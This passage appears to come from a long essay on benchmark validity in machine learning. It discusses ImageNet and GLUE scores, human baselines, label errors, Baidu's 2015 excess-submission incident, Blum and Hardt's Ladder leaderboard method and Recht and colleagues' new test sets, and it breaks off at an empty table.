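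This conclusion is weaker for camera traps. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all 12 datasets in Kornblith's earlier comparison came from the web, often through keyword searches, like ImageNet. They repeated the comparison with six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. One consists of camera-trap pictures of 15 kinds of animal. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%, on 14,071 of these pictures and tested each network on another 15,215.

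Over the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet scores tended to do better on the camera-trap pictures. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, however, the correlation was only 0.17 and the slope 0.11, so ten more points on ImageNet went with about one more point on camera-trap pictures. Correlations usually shrink when a comparison covers a narrow range of scores, so the low correlation may make the relationship look weaker than it is. The narrow range affects the slope less, and the slope is more useful to the reserve because it indicates how much accuracy a higher-ranked network would add. The slope was 0.05 or less for four of the other five datasets.

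A flat slope could also mean that the networks had already reached the highest possible accuracy. Fang and colleagues could rule this out for the camera traps, because a larger network beat the others there with 83.4%. That network had first been trained on a different, more varied collection of web data. It also had a higher ImageNet score, 85.4%, so better ImageNet models can still help. But the reserve should not pick one good network over another because of a few points on ImageNet.

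Fang and colleagues tested the networks on pictures from the same camera locations as the training pictures. The reserve may want to put cameras in new places, where the task is harder for the networks. A camera trap photographs the same background repeatedly, and a network trained at a few locations may do badly at others. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained systems on a handful of locations, tested them on locations with no training data and got poor results, especially from classifiers. According to Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, accuracy in a new region sometimes falls "catastrophically" because both the backgrounds and some of the species are new.

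New species are a separate problem because a classifier with a fixed list of species cannot name one that is not on the list. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) was the first dataset to test this directly, with a new region whose species only partly matched those in training. Changes of location are less of a problem for later models. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) describes two methods that use large pretrained models without training them on the task and match the best conventionally trained classifier at both old and new locations. But researchers were still working on the drop in performance between regions in 2026.

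The other condition for extrapolation is that the metric measures what the user needs to know. If leopards appear in one of every 200 animal pictures, a classifier that never outputs "leopard" loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. Someone who wants to monitor leopards needs to know what share of them the classifier finds, and overall accuracy gives almost no information about that.

The best evidence for this step would be a test on labeled pictures from the reserve, taken by day and by night, including some from cameras that supplied no training data. A steep drop in accuracy on those pictures would show that the inference fails. With such a test, the staff would hardly need the ImageNet score, except perhaps to decide which networks to try first, because they could generalize directly from their test pictures to future pictures from the same cameras.

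### Conceptualization: from a dataset to an ability

The developer might answer that the classifier can recognize animals, so the staff don't need to worry about particular datasets. This is a claim about an ability, and it depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures.

Freiesleben and Zezulka explain the problem using a distinction from the computational linguist David Schlangen. People can specify a task intensionally, by describing it ("name the animal in the picture"), or extensionally, by giving a set of inputs with the correct outputs. A benchmark is an extensional specification. The conceptualization inference goes from success on the listed examples to success at the described task. Experiments on further datasets help, but someone also has to argue that the examples cover what the description means.

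*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues, argues that no dataset can support this inference when the ability is as broad as visual or language understanding. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. At the end, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

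A dataset is a finite collection that particular people made at a particular time and place, whereas a general ability covers an open-ended range of situations. The examples could still be a fair test if the designers had chosen them systematically, guided by a theory of the ability. But Raji and colleagues say that the designers of the best-known benchmarks mostly took what was convenient, and that a larger dataset would not solve the problem.

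The generalization inference can work from a finite test, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people can give a good estimate for a whole country. A poll works because the pollster has a list, or at least a clear idea, of the population and can draw from it at random. Nobody has a list of all situations that call for understanding language, so the argument depends on how the designers chose their tasks. The records for GLUE and ImageNet differ in this respect.

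GLUE's creators began with about 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. They dropped some because of licensing problems or complicated formats, and others because existing models already did too well on them. The last rule makes sense for a competition but distorts a test of understanding, because it leaves out what models could already do. Of the nine remaining tasks, two use single sentences, seven use pairs of sentences, and none requires a conversation or a long text.

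Raji and colleagues object that these tasks do not systematically cover the skills needed for understanding. The tasks omit pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the situation, as when "It's cold in here" is a request to close the window. They also say that GLUE does not deal properly with negation, which is only partly fair, because the diagnostic set tests negation but does not count toward the average score. Another complaint is that the benchmark mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. The same grammar applies to any subject, but sentences might presuppose endlessly many facts about the world, so a test of English can be much more complete than a test of world knowledge.

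The argument succeeds for GLUE. The average score measures performance on nine tasks that researchers found interesting and practical in 2018, and Raji and colleagues accept that it can show whether a model does well across them.

ImageNet is a harder case for them. They call its categories seemingly arbitrary, but according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the organizers of the competition first drew 1,000 categories at random from more than 5,000 candidates and removed only a few obscure ones by hand. A random draw is more systematic than a survey of colleagues. But the candidates came from WordNet, whose contents do not reflect how often people need to recognize each thing, and the organizers then added 90 breeds of dog.

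Dog breeds now make up about 12% of the categories, which can change how classifiers rank. Suppose one classifier gets 95% of the dog pictures and 84% of the others right, and a second gets 60% and 88%. The first scores 85.3% overall and the second 84.6%. The first ranks higher, although the second is more accurate on the other pictures and would probably be a better choice for a reserve without dogs. Telling similar breeds apart is a real visual skill, and it may resemble telling similar antelopes apart, but nobody has shown that it should count for about an eighth of a measure of image recognition.

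The pictures within each category are also a selection. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that Hindi search terms would have produced very different pictures, even for everyday words like "spice". The objects also tend to be in the center of the picture, but an animal that walks past a camera trap may be half outside the frame.

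Top-5 accuracy is also a poor measure of the ability to classify images. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer". The metric counts the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" as correct and "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" as wrong, even though all five of the latter would be plausible for a dog sitting in a street. They conclude that ImageNet is a plausible measure of image classification within a certain scope, but that the single label per image and the top-5 metric are serious limitations.

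To support the claim that the classifier can recognize animals, the developer would need to show that it names many species correctly in many kinds of picture, including unusual poses and surroundings, and that the animal itself determines its answers. If the answers changed when someone replaced only the background, that would be strong evidence against the claim, however high the score.

### Replies: narrower claims

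A benchmark that fails to measure a general ability may still be good evidence for a more modest claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build their framework in *Measurement to Meaning* on this idea. They first ask whether the claim someone wants to make concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

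The framework then asks for up to five kinds of evidence:

- content validity: the test covers the relevant cases;
- criterion validity: its scores predict, or agree with, an accepted standard;
- construct validity: it measures the intended ability;
- external validity: the results hold in other settings;
- consequential validity: using the results has acceptable effects.

A claim needs more evidence of validity the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to three claims about ImageNet. The most modest is that a network design can learn to predict a fixed set of labels. ImageNet supports this well, and the claim doesn't require construct validity because it is about measurable accuracy. The second is that networks learn visual features that are useful for other classification tasks. Better results after fine-tuning support this, although it is hard to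 rule out that some of the features are peculiar to ImageNet. The broadest is that the score measures overall visual understanding. The evidence for this is thin, because understanding a scene also involves locating objects and judging their spatial and causal relations.

In Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, a broader conclusion rests on all the steps before it. Salaudeen and colleagues allow a shortcut for practical purposes. If scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, a teacher can use the first to estimate the second without settling what mathematical reasoning is. Likewise, if ImageNet scores reliably predicted accuracy on camera-trap pictures, the reserve could use them without a theory of image recognition. Salaudeen and colleagues mention wildlife classification as an application in which good ImageNet models often perform well, but the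 results of Fang and colleagues suggest that the prediction becomes weak among the better networks, the ones a developer would offer.

The shortcut is risky even when the correlation is strong. Without an explanation of why two scores correlate, nobody can tell when they will stop correlating, for example in a new region or with a new type of network. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that AI research lacks such explanations. Cronbach and Meehl called them nomological networks, maps of how abilities relate to one another and to things people can measure.

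Raji and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they too want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. The main difference is that Salaudeen and colleagues mostly ask the people who make claims from scores to be careful, while Raji and colleagues also blame the way researchers present and name their benchmarks. The newspaper stories about SQuAD support Raji and colleagues on this point, because the reporters took the word "reading" from specialists.

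Explicit claims are still far from standard. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading conferences. About half tested abstract abilities such as "reasoning" without a clear and agreed definition, and only about half came with a justification that they measured what they should. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many benchmarks could not show that a difference in scores was more than chance.

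### Decision: using the classifier

Even if tests in the reserve show that the classifier is good at naming the local animals, the staff still have to decide what to do with it. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are so different that the word "validity" should not cover both. Freiesleben and Zezulka keep both in one framework but agree that neither settles the other, since a correctly interpreted score can still be put to a bad use.

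The decision inference concerns a rule, such as "record the classifier's answer without a human check if its accuracy in the local test is above 95%". Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, first ask whether the rule reflects the possible harms and benefits. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, quoted by Raji and colleagues, observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. In the reserve, confusing two common deer species may hardly matter, but missing the only leopard could lead staff to stop protecting its habitat.

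Accuracy may also be a poor guide to how well a classifier estimates the quantity the staff want to know. *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (2025) tested a model that finds camera-trap videos in which animals react to the camera. Ecologists remove these videos before they estimate how many animals live in an area. The estimate was 20.77% higher with the model's labels than with experts' labels. The paper also cites research on wild birds in which a classifier with low accuracy still led to reliable conclusions about behavior. Both results are possible because mistakes add up in a total unless they go in opposite directions and cancel out. The staff could check which happens in the reserve by comparing population estimates based on the classifier's labels with estimates based on human labels.

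The second condition is fairness across subgroups, which matters most when a system makes predictions about people. For a wildlife survey, the closest equivalent is to check the results for each species and each site, because a good average can hide a camera at which the classifier is nearly always wrong. The third condition concerns wider effects compared with the alternatives. For instance, if the staff stop looking at the pictures, they may not notice when the classifier begins to fail. Having a person check a random sample every month would avoid this.

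The more harm a system could cause, the stronger the evidence for trusting it must be. Salaudeen and colleagues advise decision makers to decide how much risk they will accept before looking at the results, and point out that the same claim and evidence can justify using a system in one setting and rejecting it in another. The reserve could reasonably use the classifier to sort a backlog of pictures, where a person can correct mistakes later, but refuse to rely on it to warn a nearby village about elephants.

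## Human baselines and label errors

From 2015 on, researchers announced that models had reached or passed "human level" on one benchmark after another. Such a claim depends on the human baseline, which is the score that people obtained under stated conditions, and on the answer key, which is the set of labels that counts as correct for both people and models. On both ImageNet and GLUE, the uncertainty in the baseline and the answer key was often as large as a model's lead over people or over another model.

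### Two people and 1,000 categories

After the 2014 competition, Russakovsky and colleagues compared the winning network, GoogLeNet, with people. They built a web page where an annotator saw a test picture beside a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and chose five categories. Similar categories were listed together, and the annotator could scroll or search the list. Labeling a picture took about a minute on average, but a rare breed of dog or bird could take several minutes.

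Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed. The human baseline therefore came from two annotators who practiced first. One practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practiced on only 100 images and then labeled 258 with an error of about 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. In nearly half of their errors, the second annotator had not noticed that the right category was on the list.

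The 5.1% error rate that later papers call human performance on ImageNet comes from one practiced person. With 1,500 images, its 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points. The two annotators differed by much more, about seven points, which Russakovsky and colleagues attribute to practice.

They also calculated an "optimistic" estimate of human error from the 204 images that both annotators had labeled, counting an image as correct if either annotator got it right. Both failed on only five images, an error of 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 4.9%. This suggests that several people working together could beat one person, because the two annotators tended to make different mistakes. But the estimate favors people, because two annotators have up to ten guesses between them, whereas GoogLeNet had five, and nobody had to decide which annotator to believe.

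People and GoogLeNet also failed on different pictures. About 37% of the first annotator's errors involved similar breeds or species, and another 24% involved categories the annotator had overlooked. Only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors involved similar breeds or species, but 21% involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs with a color filter. The annotator never missed an object because it was small or thin.

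In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence, what they can do, from performance, what they do under particular conditions. An annotator who rejects "Kelpie" for a brown dog because all 13 example Kelpies have black coats makes a performance error, which reveals little about how well the annotator can see dogs. The same caution applies to machines. Russakovsky and colleagues expected that researchers could fix some of GoogLeNet's failures fairly easily, including those on filtered and rotated pictures.

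### The claim to have passed 5.1%

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), whose subtitle includes the words "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", reported a top-5 error of 4.94% from six networks combined. The best single network had an error of 5.71%, worse than the first annotator's.

The lead over the annotator was 0.16 percentage points, or about two images in a sample of 1,500. That is far less than the 1.1-point margin of error on the human figure, so the result supports only the claim that the six networks together did about as well as one practiced person on this exercise. The later winners, with error rates of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, had leads too large for sampling error to explain.

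He and colleagues warned that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision at recognizing objects in general. Most people can easily see that a picture shows a bird, a dog or a flower but cannot name the species, which ImageNet often requires. On everyday objects, machines still made mistakes that people would not. Within ImageNet, the networks made no errors in 113 categories but missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. He and colleagues thought that recognizing the spotlights required understanding context.

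The warning also applies to the later winners, because a lower error on the same test adds no evidence about other tests. However, the warning appears only near the end of the paper, while the claim is in the title.

### GLUE and the crowdworkers

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on all nine GLUE tasks with a single method. They hired non-experts through an online platform. For each task, workers read brief instructions and practiced on 20 examples, where they could click a button to see the correct answers. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue, but this was a weak filter because they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then labeled each of 500 test examples per task (145 for WNLI). The majority vote counted as the human answer, except in the sentence-similarity task, where Nangia and Bowman averaged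 the five ratings.

The average score was 87.1. BERT scored 80.5 at the time, and BigBird, a BERT variant and the best system in May 2019, scored 83.9.

Nangia and Bowman have good evidence for calling their estimate conservative. On CoLA, the test of grammatical judgment, the workers scored 66.4, whereas doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in earlier research. On QQP, the task of deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same, BERT's F1 score was more than 12 points higher than the workers'. But BERT had trained on 364,000 examples with Quora's labels, and Nangia and Bowman had been unable to write short instructions that matched those labels. When they fine-tuned BERT on only 500 examples, its F1 score fell to 51.2, below the workers' 59.5.

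Part of a model's lead on such a task therefore comes from learning where the dataset's creators drew the line between "same" and "different". This raises the model's score, but it makes the model more useful only to people who draw the line in the same place.

Nangia and Bowman also looked at the examples on which all five workers agreed. People scored 93.7 on these and BERT 83.5, so the human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Nangia and Bowman conclude that unclear instructions had held the workers back. The comparison favors people to some extent, because it leaves out the examples on which they disagreed. The overall human score of 87.1 is also probably higher than a single worker would have achieved, because a majority vote of five cancels out many individual mistakes.

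The 3.2-point human lead over BigBird, the best system in May 2019, was also less solid than the averages suggest. All of it came from WNLI, a task with 145 examples, where people scored 95.9 and BigBird scored 65.1, no better than always giving the more common answer. Because GLUE weights all tasks equally, WNLI alone added 3.4 points to the human lead. On the other eight tasks, people and BigBird both averaged about 86, with BigBird marginally ahead.

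### Objections to "superhuman" scores

By 2023, the human baseline had dropped to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard and to 8th on the leaderboard of its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The best models outscored the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the creators of such benchmarks had measured human performance.

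On most of these tasks, people answered only part of the test set used to score the models. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the human score of 89.0 comes from 100 examples, 3% of the test set. A random sample of that size favors neither people nor models, but it has a margin of error of about six points. The best model led by 3.4 points on BoolQ, so its lead could be due to chance.

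Researchers also calculated the human scores differently from task to task. Most are majority votes of several workers, but one is an average of individual scores. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers graded one worker's answer against those of the others, which probably underestimates human performance. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, a reading task on which the best model beat the human score by 7.8 points. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low-paid workers do not always try hard. They also point out that IBM's Deep Blue played the chess champion Garry Kasparov, whereas language models are compared with workers who have had a few minutes of training.

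Some answers in the key are wrong. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The answer in the key is yes, although the passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. In another example, the key accepts "Mass of the object" as a factor that changes motion but rejects "The object's mass".

These objections differ in strength. Small samples make the human score less precise, and low pay may have lowered the score, but nobody has shown that the models' leads would disappear with better samples and pay. Declerck and colleagues find no real evidence that language models are superhuman, but they acknowledge that without proper experiments they cannot claim that people are still better.

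The errors in the answer key are a more serious problem because they can favor models over humans. A model trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn patterns in the labels, including patterns in the mistakes. A careful human reader has no way to predict those mistakes and loses points for giving the correct answer when the label is wrong.

### Wrong and missing labels in ImageNet

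The organizers inspected the mistakes of their first annotator and of GoogLeNet, and from these estimated that 99.7% of ImageNet's labels were correct. This check would probably have missed a wrong label that both had included among their five guesses, because those guesses would have counted as correct. Researchers who later examined the labels more directly found many more errors.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, trace many of the errors to the way workers confirmed labels, one suggested name at a time. A worker asked only about "quill" might accept it for a picture that "feather boa" fits better. They also blame the limit of one label per image and nearly identical categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook".

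Beyer and colleagues relabeled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set because the true test labels are secret. Six models suggested labels for each image. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label if all six models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged the suggestions side by side, up to eight at a time. The resulting set, called ReaL (Reassessed Labels), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images have no label and are left out of the score. A prediction is correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

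ImageNet's original labels are 90.02% accurate when measured against the new labels. Two models trained on ImageNet scored higher, NoisyStudent with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%, so their predictions matched human judgments more often than the original labels did.

Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues also relabeled 20,000 of the validation images in 2020. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), roughly 20% of these have more than one valid label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that Shankar and colleagues recommend dropping the problematic images, calculating the accuracy for each category and averaging the results when scoring with their labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* extends these labels with the help of experts. Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that roughly half of the top models' remaining mistakes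 were not real mistakes.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten datasets. An algorithm first flagged examples for which a trained model gave the official label a low probability and another label a high one. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, and the official label counted as an error if fewer than three of them accepted it. They found errors in an average of at least 3.3% of examples across the ten datasets.

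Only 15 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had wrong labels. But methods that reach 99.87% accuracy miss only about 13 images, so any further improvement might consist of matching wrong labels.

For ImageNet, the workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged images, which is 6% of the validation set. Northcutt and colleagues then had experts check a sample of flagged and unflagged images. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' 5 seconds, and found problems with 16% of the images the algorithm had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues therefore raised their estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. This figure includes images for which the official label is right but a second label also fits. Without these, the experts' results imply that about 9% of the labels are wrong.

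The most thorough check so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) present in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, gave them related categories to work on together and had them draw a box around every object that stood out at first sight. The annotators could consult suggestions from models and a database of wildlife photographs. In one case, they used a reverse image search to trace a picture labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same.

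Volkov and colleagues find that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories. They find several valid labels for 33.3% of images, far more than earlier studies did, partly because the annotators at first tried to mark every object they could find.

This key has errors too. Volkov and colleagues note that their annotators were all European, were not wildlife experts and may have been influenced by the models' suggestions. Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. By his count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. About one label in eight is wrong, but for many individual images it is still unclear whether the label is wrong.

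### Do noisy labels still rank models correctly?

Some researchers think that wrong labels matter little for comparing models. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems web page about the institute's research, reports a proof that noisy labels are not a problem for reliable benchmarking. If annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect just one label per example, intuitively because a fixed number of labels is more useful spread over many examples than concentrated on a few.

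A simple formula shows when wrong labels are harmless. Let ε be the share of images with a wrong label, a the model's accuracy on the images with correct labels, and r the share of the other images on which the model gives the same wrong label as the key. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) · a + ε · r

If the wrong labels are random, a model will almost never match them among 1,000 categories, so r, the rate at which it repeats the key's mistakes, is close to 0 for every model. If 12% of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.12), a one-point lead in a, the accuracy on correctly labeled images, shrinks to 0.88 points, but the better model still ranks higher. The ranking can be wrong if the mistakes follow a pattern that some models learn better than others. A model with an r of 0.4 gains 1.2 points over a model with an r of 0.3 because it repeats more of the key's mistakes.

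ImageNet's label errors follow patterns. By ReImageNet's count, 43,964 of the 50,000 original labels are correct, so a model that matched every correct label and no wrong one would score 87.9%. NoisyStudent scored 88.4% in 2020, so it must have matched some wrong labels. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for each group of images imply that EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, repeated the wrong label for at least a third of the 4,150 images on which the original label is wrong but another category fits. The likely reason is that ImageNet's creators labeled the training images by the same procedure, so a model can learn to mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper as the workers did.

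Models can also learn which of several correct labels ImageNet uses for a picture. Of the pictures labeled "desktop computer", 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label on about 30% of these pictures. NoisyStudent matched it on 71%, which they call exploiting a bias in the labels. Part of the difference may reflect a legitimate skill, since a picture found by searching for "desktop computer" may well have the computer as its main subject. But Volkov and colleagues say that the original label often does not name the most prominent object.

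These effects are large enough to cancel or reverse small leads. NoisyStudent was 0.83 points ahead of BiT-L on the original labels but only 0.01 points ahead on ReaL. Some of this change may be because BiT-L was one of the six models that suggested labels for ReaL, while NoisyStudent was not. But the pattern also appears across the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, where an extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half and only 0.51 among the stronger half.

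Volkov and colleagues report top-1 accuracies under both keys for the images with at least one valid label:

| Model | Original labels | Rank | ReImageNet labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 1 | 91.38% | 1 |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82% | 2 | 90.52% | 2 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07% | 3 | 88.23% | 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 4 | 88.99% | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 5 | 87.69% | 7 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 6 | 88.43% | 4 |
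| SigLIP | 84.87% | 7 | 87.86% | 6 |

All scores rise, partly because the new key accepts several answers, but the three SigLIP models gain the most. They were trained on pictures paired with text. Volkov and colleagues class the other four as supervised models, which depend more on labels like ImageNet's. EffNetV2 led SigLIP2 by 1.25 points on the original labels, far more than chance would explain with 48,114 images, but trails it by 0.20 points on the new ones. Large language models that accept images, such as GPT-5.4, gain five to six points but still score below all the models in the table.

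The order of the top two models did not change. Northcutt and colleagues also found that the ranking of 34 models stayed almost the same after they removed the errors. The institute's page cites another result in favor of benchmarks, in which well-known network designs kept the same ranking on a new and much noisier dataset.

Northcutt and colleagues also report a reversal in model rankings, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Among 34 models tested only on the images with corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, the smallest ResNet, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models learn more of the label errors. But they had used ResNet-50, a larger ResNet, to find the errors, and an image got a corrected label only if people agreed with ResNet-50's suggestion. This selection probably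 favors networks whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's.

The counterclaim is therefore right about large differences and about models that learned from the same labels in similar ways. AlexNet's lead of about ten points in 2012 is too large for label errors to overturn, but they could overturn a lead of about one point, especially between models trained differently. By 2020, many claims of a new record depended on leads of that size.

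For someone who plans to rely on a model, its error rate matters as well as its rank, and the error rate depends heavily on which labels are used for scoring. GPT-5.4 has an error rate of about 27% with the original labels and 22% with the new ones.

Wrong labels also distort estimates of which images are difficult for models. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among those he could check, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object. Benchmark builders who keep only the images that models fail on therefore collect label errors along with the hard cases. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet portion with corrected answers, the best model's accuracy changed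 by about one point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

Northcutt and colleagues advise developers to correct their test labels before choosing a model, because real-world datasets usually have more label errors than well-known benchmarks. A developer with a limited budget can start with the images for which the candidate models' predictions differ from the label or from one another. But this check will miss errors where the models all predict the same wrong label that the dataset gives, as with the two snakes, so an expert should also review a random sample of the remaining images.

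## How scores changed on newly collected data

Collecting new pictures and running the same models on them is a harder test of a score than correcting the labels on the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two benchmarks and found that accuracy on ImageNet fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. Accuracy may have fallen because years of repeated testing had fitted the models to the old test pictures, which would undermine the generalization inference, or because the new pictures were harder, which would cast doubt on the extrapolation inference.

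### How repeated testing inflates a score

Adaptivity is the dependence of models on a test set that arises when researchers reuse it to choose among them. Testing many models does little harm by itself. If a team settles on k models before it sees any scores, the probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

where n is the number of test examples. With 100,000 examples, this formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.43 points for one model and 0.67 points for 200.

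The formula no longer applies once the team uses each score to design the next model. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. The attacker, who knows nothing about the task, submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and builds a final list from their majority answer to each question. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With n = 4,000 test questions and k = 200 random lists, the final list scores about 55% on average, although it does no better than chance on new questions. The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n).

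### Baidu's extra submissions

ImageNet's organizers kept the test labels secret and allowed only two submissions a week. In May 2015 they noticed that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had exceeded this limit. According to their statement on the ImageNet website (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, a period in which the rule allowed about 48 submissions. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

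Baidu had claimed a record top-5 error of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). The organizers explained that Baidu's extra submissions let the team pick the best of many similar models by test score and use test results to choose which methods to research further.

With 100,000 test images and an error rate of about 4.6%, one standard error is 0.07 points. If a team tested 200 equally good models whose scores varied independently, the highest score would overstate that model's accuracy by roughly 0.18 points. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. The actual gain from picking the best score was probably smaller, because similar networks make similar mistakes, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The team's gain from letting test results guide its research is much harder to estimate.

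The organizers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others' and asked it to stay out of the competition for 12 months. Ren Wu, the scientist who signed the team's reply, apologized for what he called a mistake. Baidu dismissed him after an internal inquiry, but he told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the cheating allegation was baseless.

### The Ladder

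A weekly limit works only if teams respect it. Blum and Hardt instead proposed restricting how much a team learns from each submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new score with the team's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score, and the team learns only that it has made no clear progress. This hides most of the small chance differences that the attack with random lists exploits. In a version for real competitions, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two models' scores.

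With the Ladder, the error of the best score on the leaderboard is at most proportional to the cube root of (log(kn)/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, whatever strategy the team uses. For a test set of 100,000 examples, going from 200 to 20,000 submissions raises this bound by less than 10%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase in submissions allows about ten times as much inflation.

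The simplest version of the Ladder assumes each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for the same guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a team had 30 accounts, as in the Baidu case, the organizers might need about 30 times as much data.

Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, whose scores showed little sign of inflation. They suggest that reusing a test set sometimes does little harm because researchers who use it only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

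### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues looked for signs of such harm in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains tiny color photographs in ten categories. Training on it takes little compute, so researchers had probably tuned more models to it than to ImageNet. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the validation set, which most papers had used for testing.

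The creators of CIFAR-10 took its pictures from a larger collection called Tiny Images and paid students to label them. Recht and colleagues drew new pictures from the same collection, and two graduate students among them did the labeling. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing website Flickr, as the original team had, and kept only pictures from about the same years as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 pictures and marked those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who marked it is called its selection frequency.

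The grids also contained pictures from the original validation set, so Recht and colleagues could measure how often workers marked the old pictures and choose new ones with a similar spread of selection frequencies in each category. After removing mistakes by hand, they had 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Every model did worse on the new images, with drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. A few examples show the pattern:

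| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
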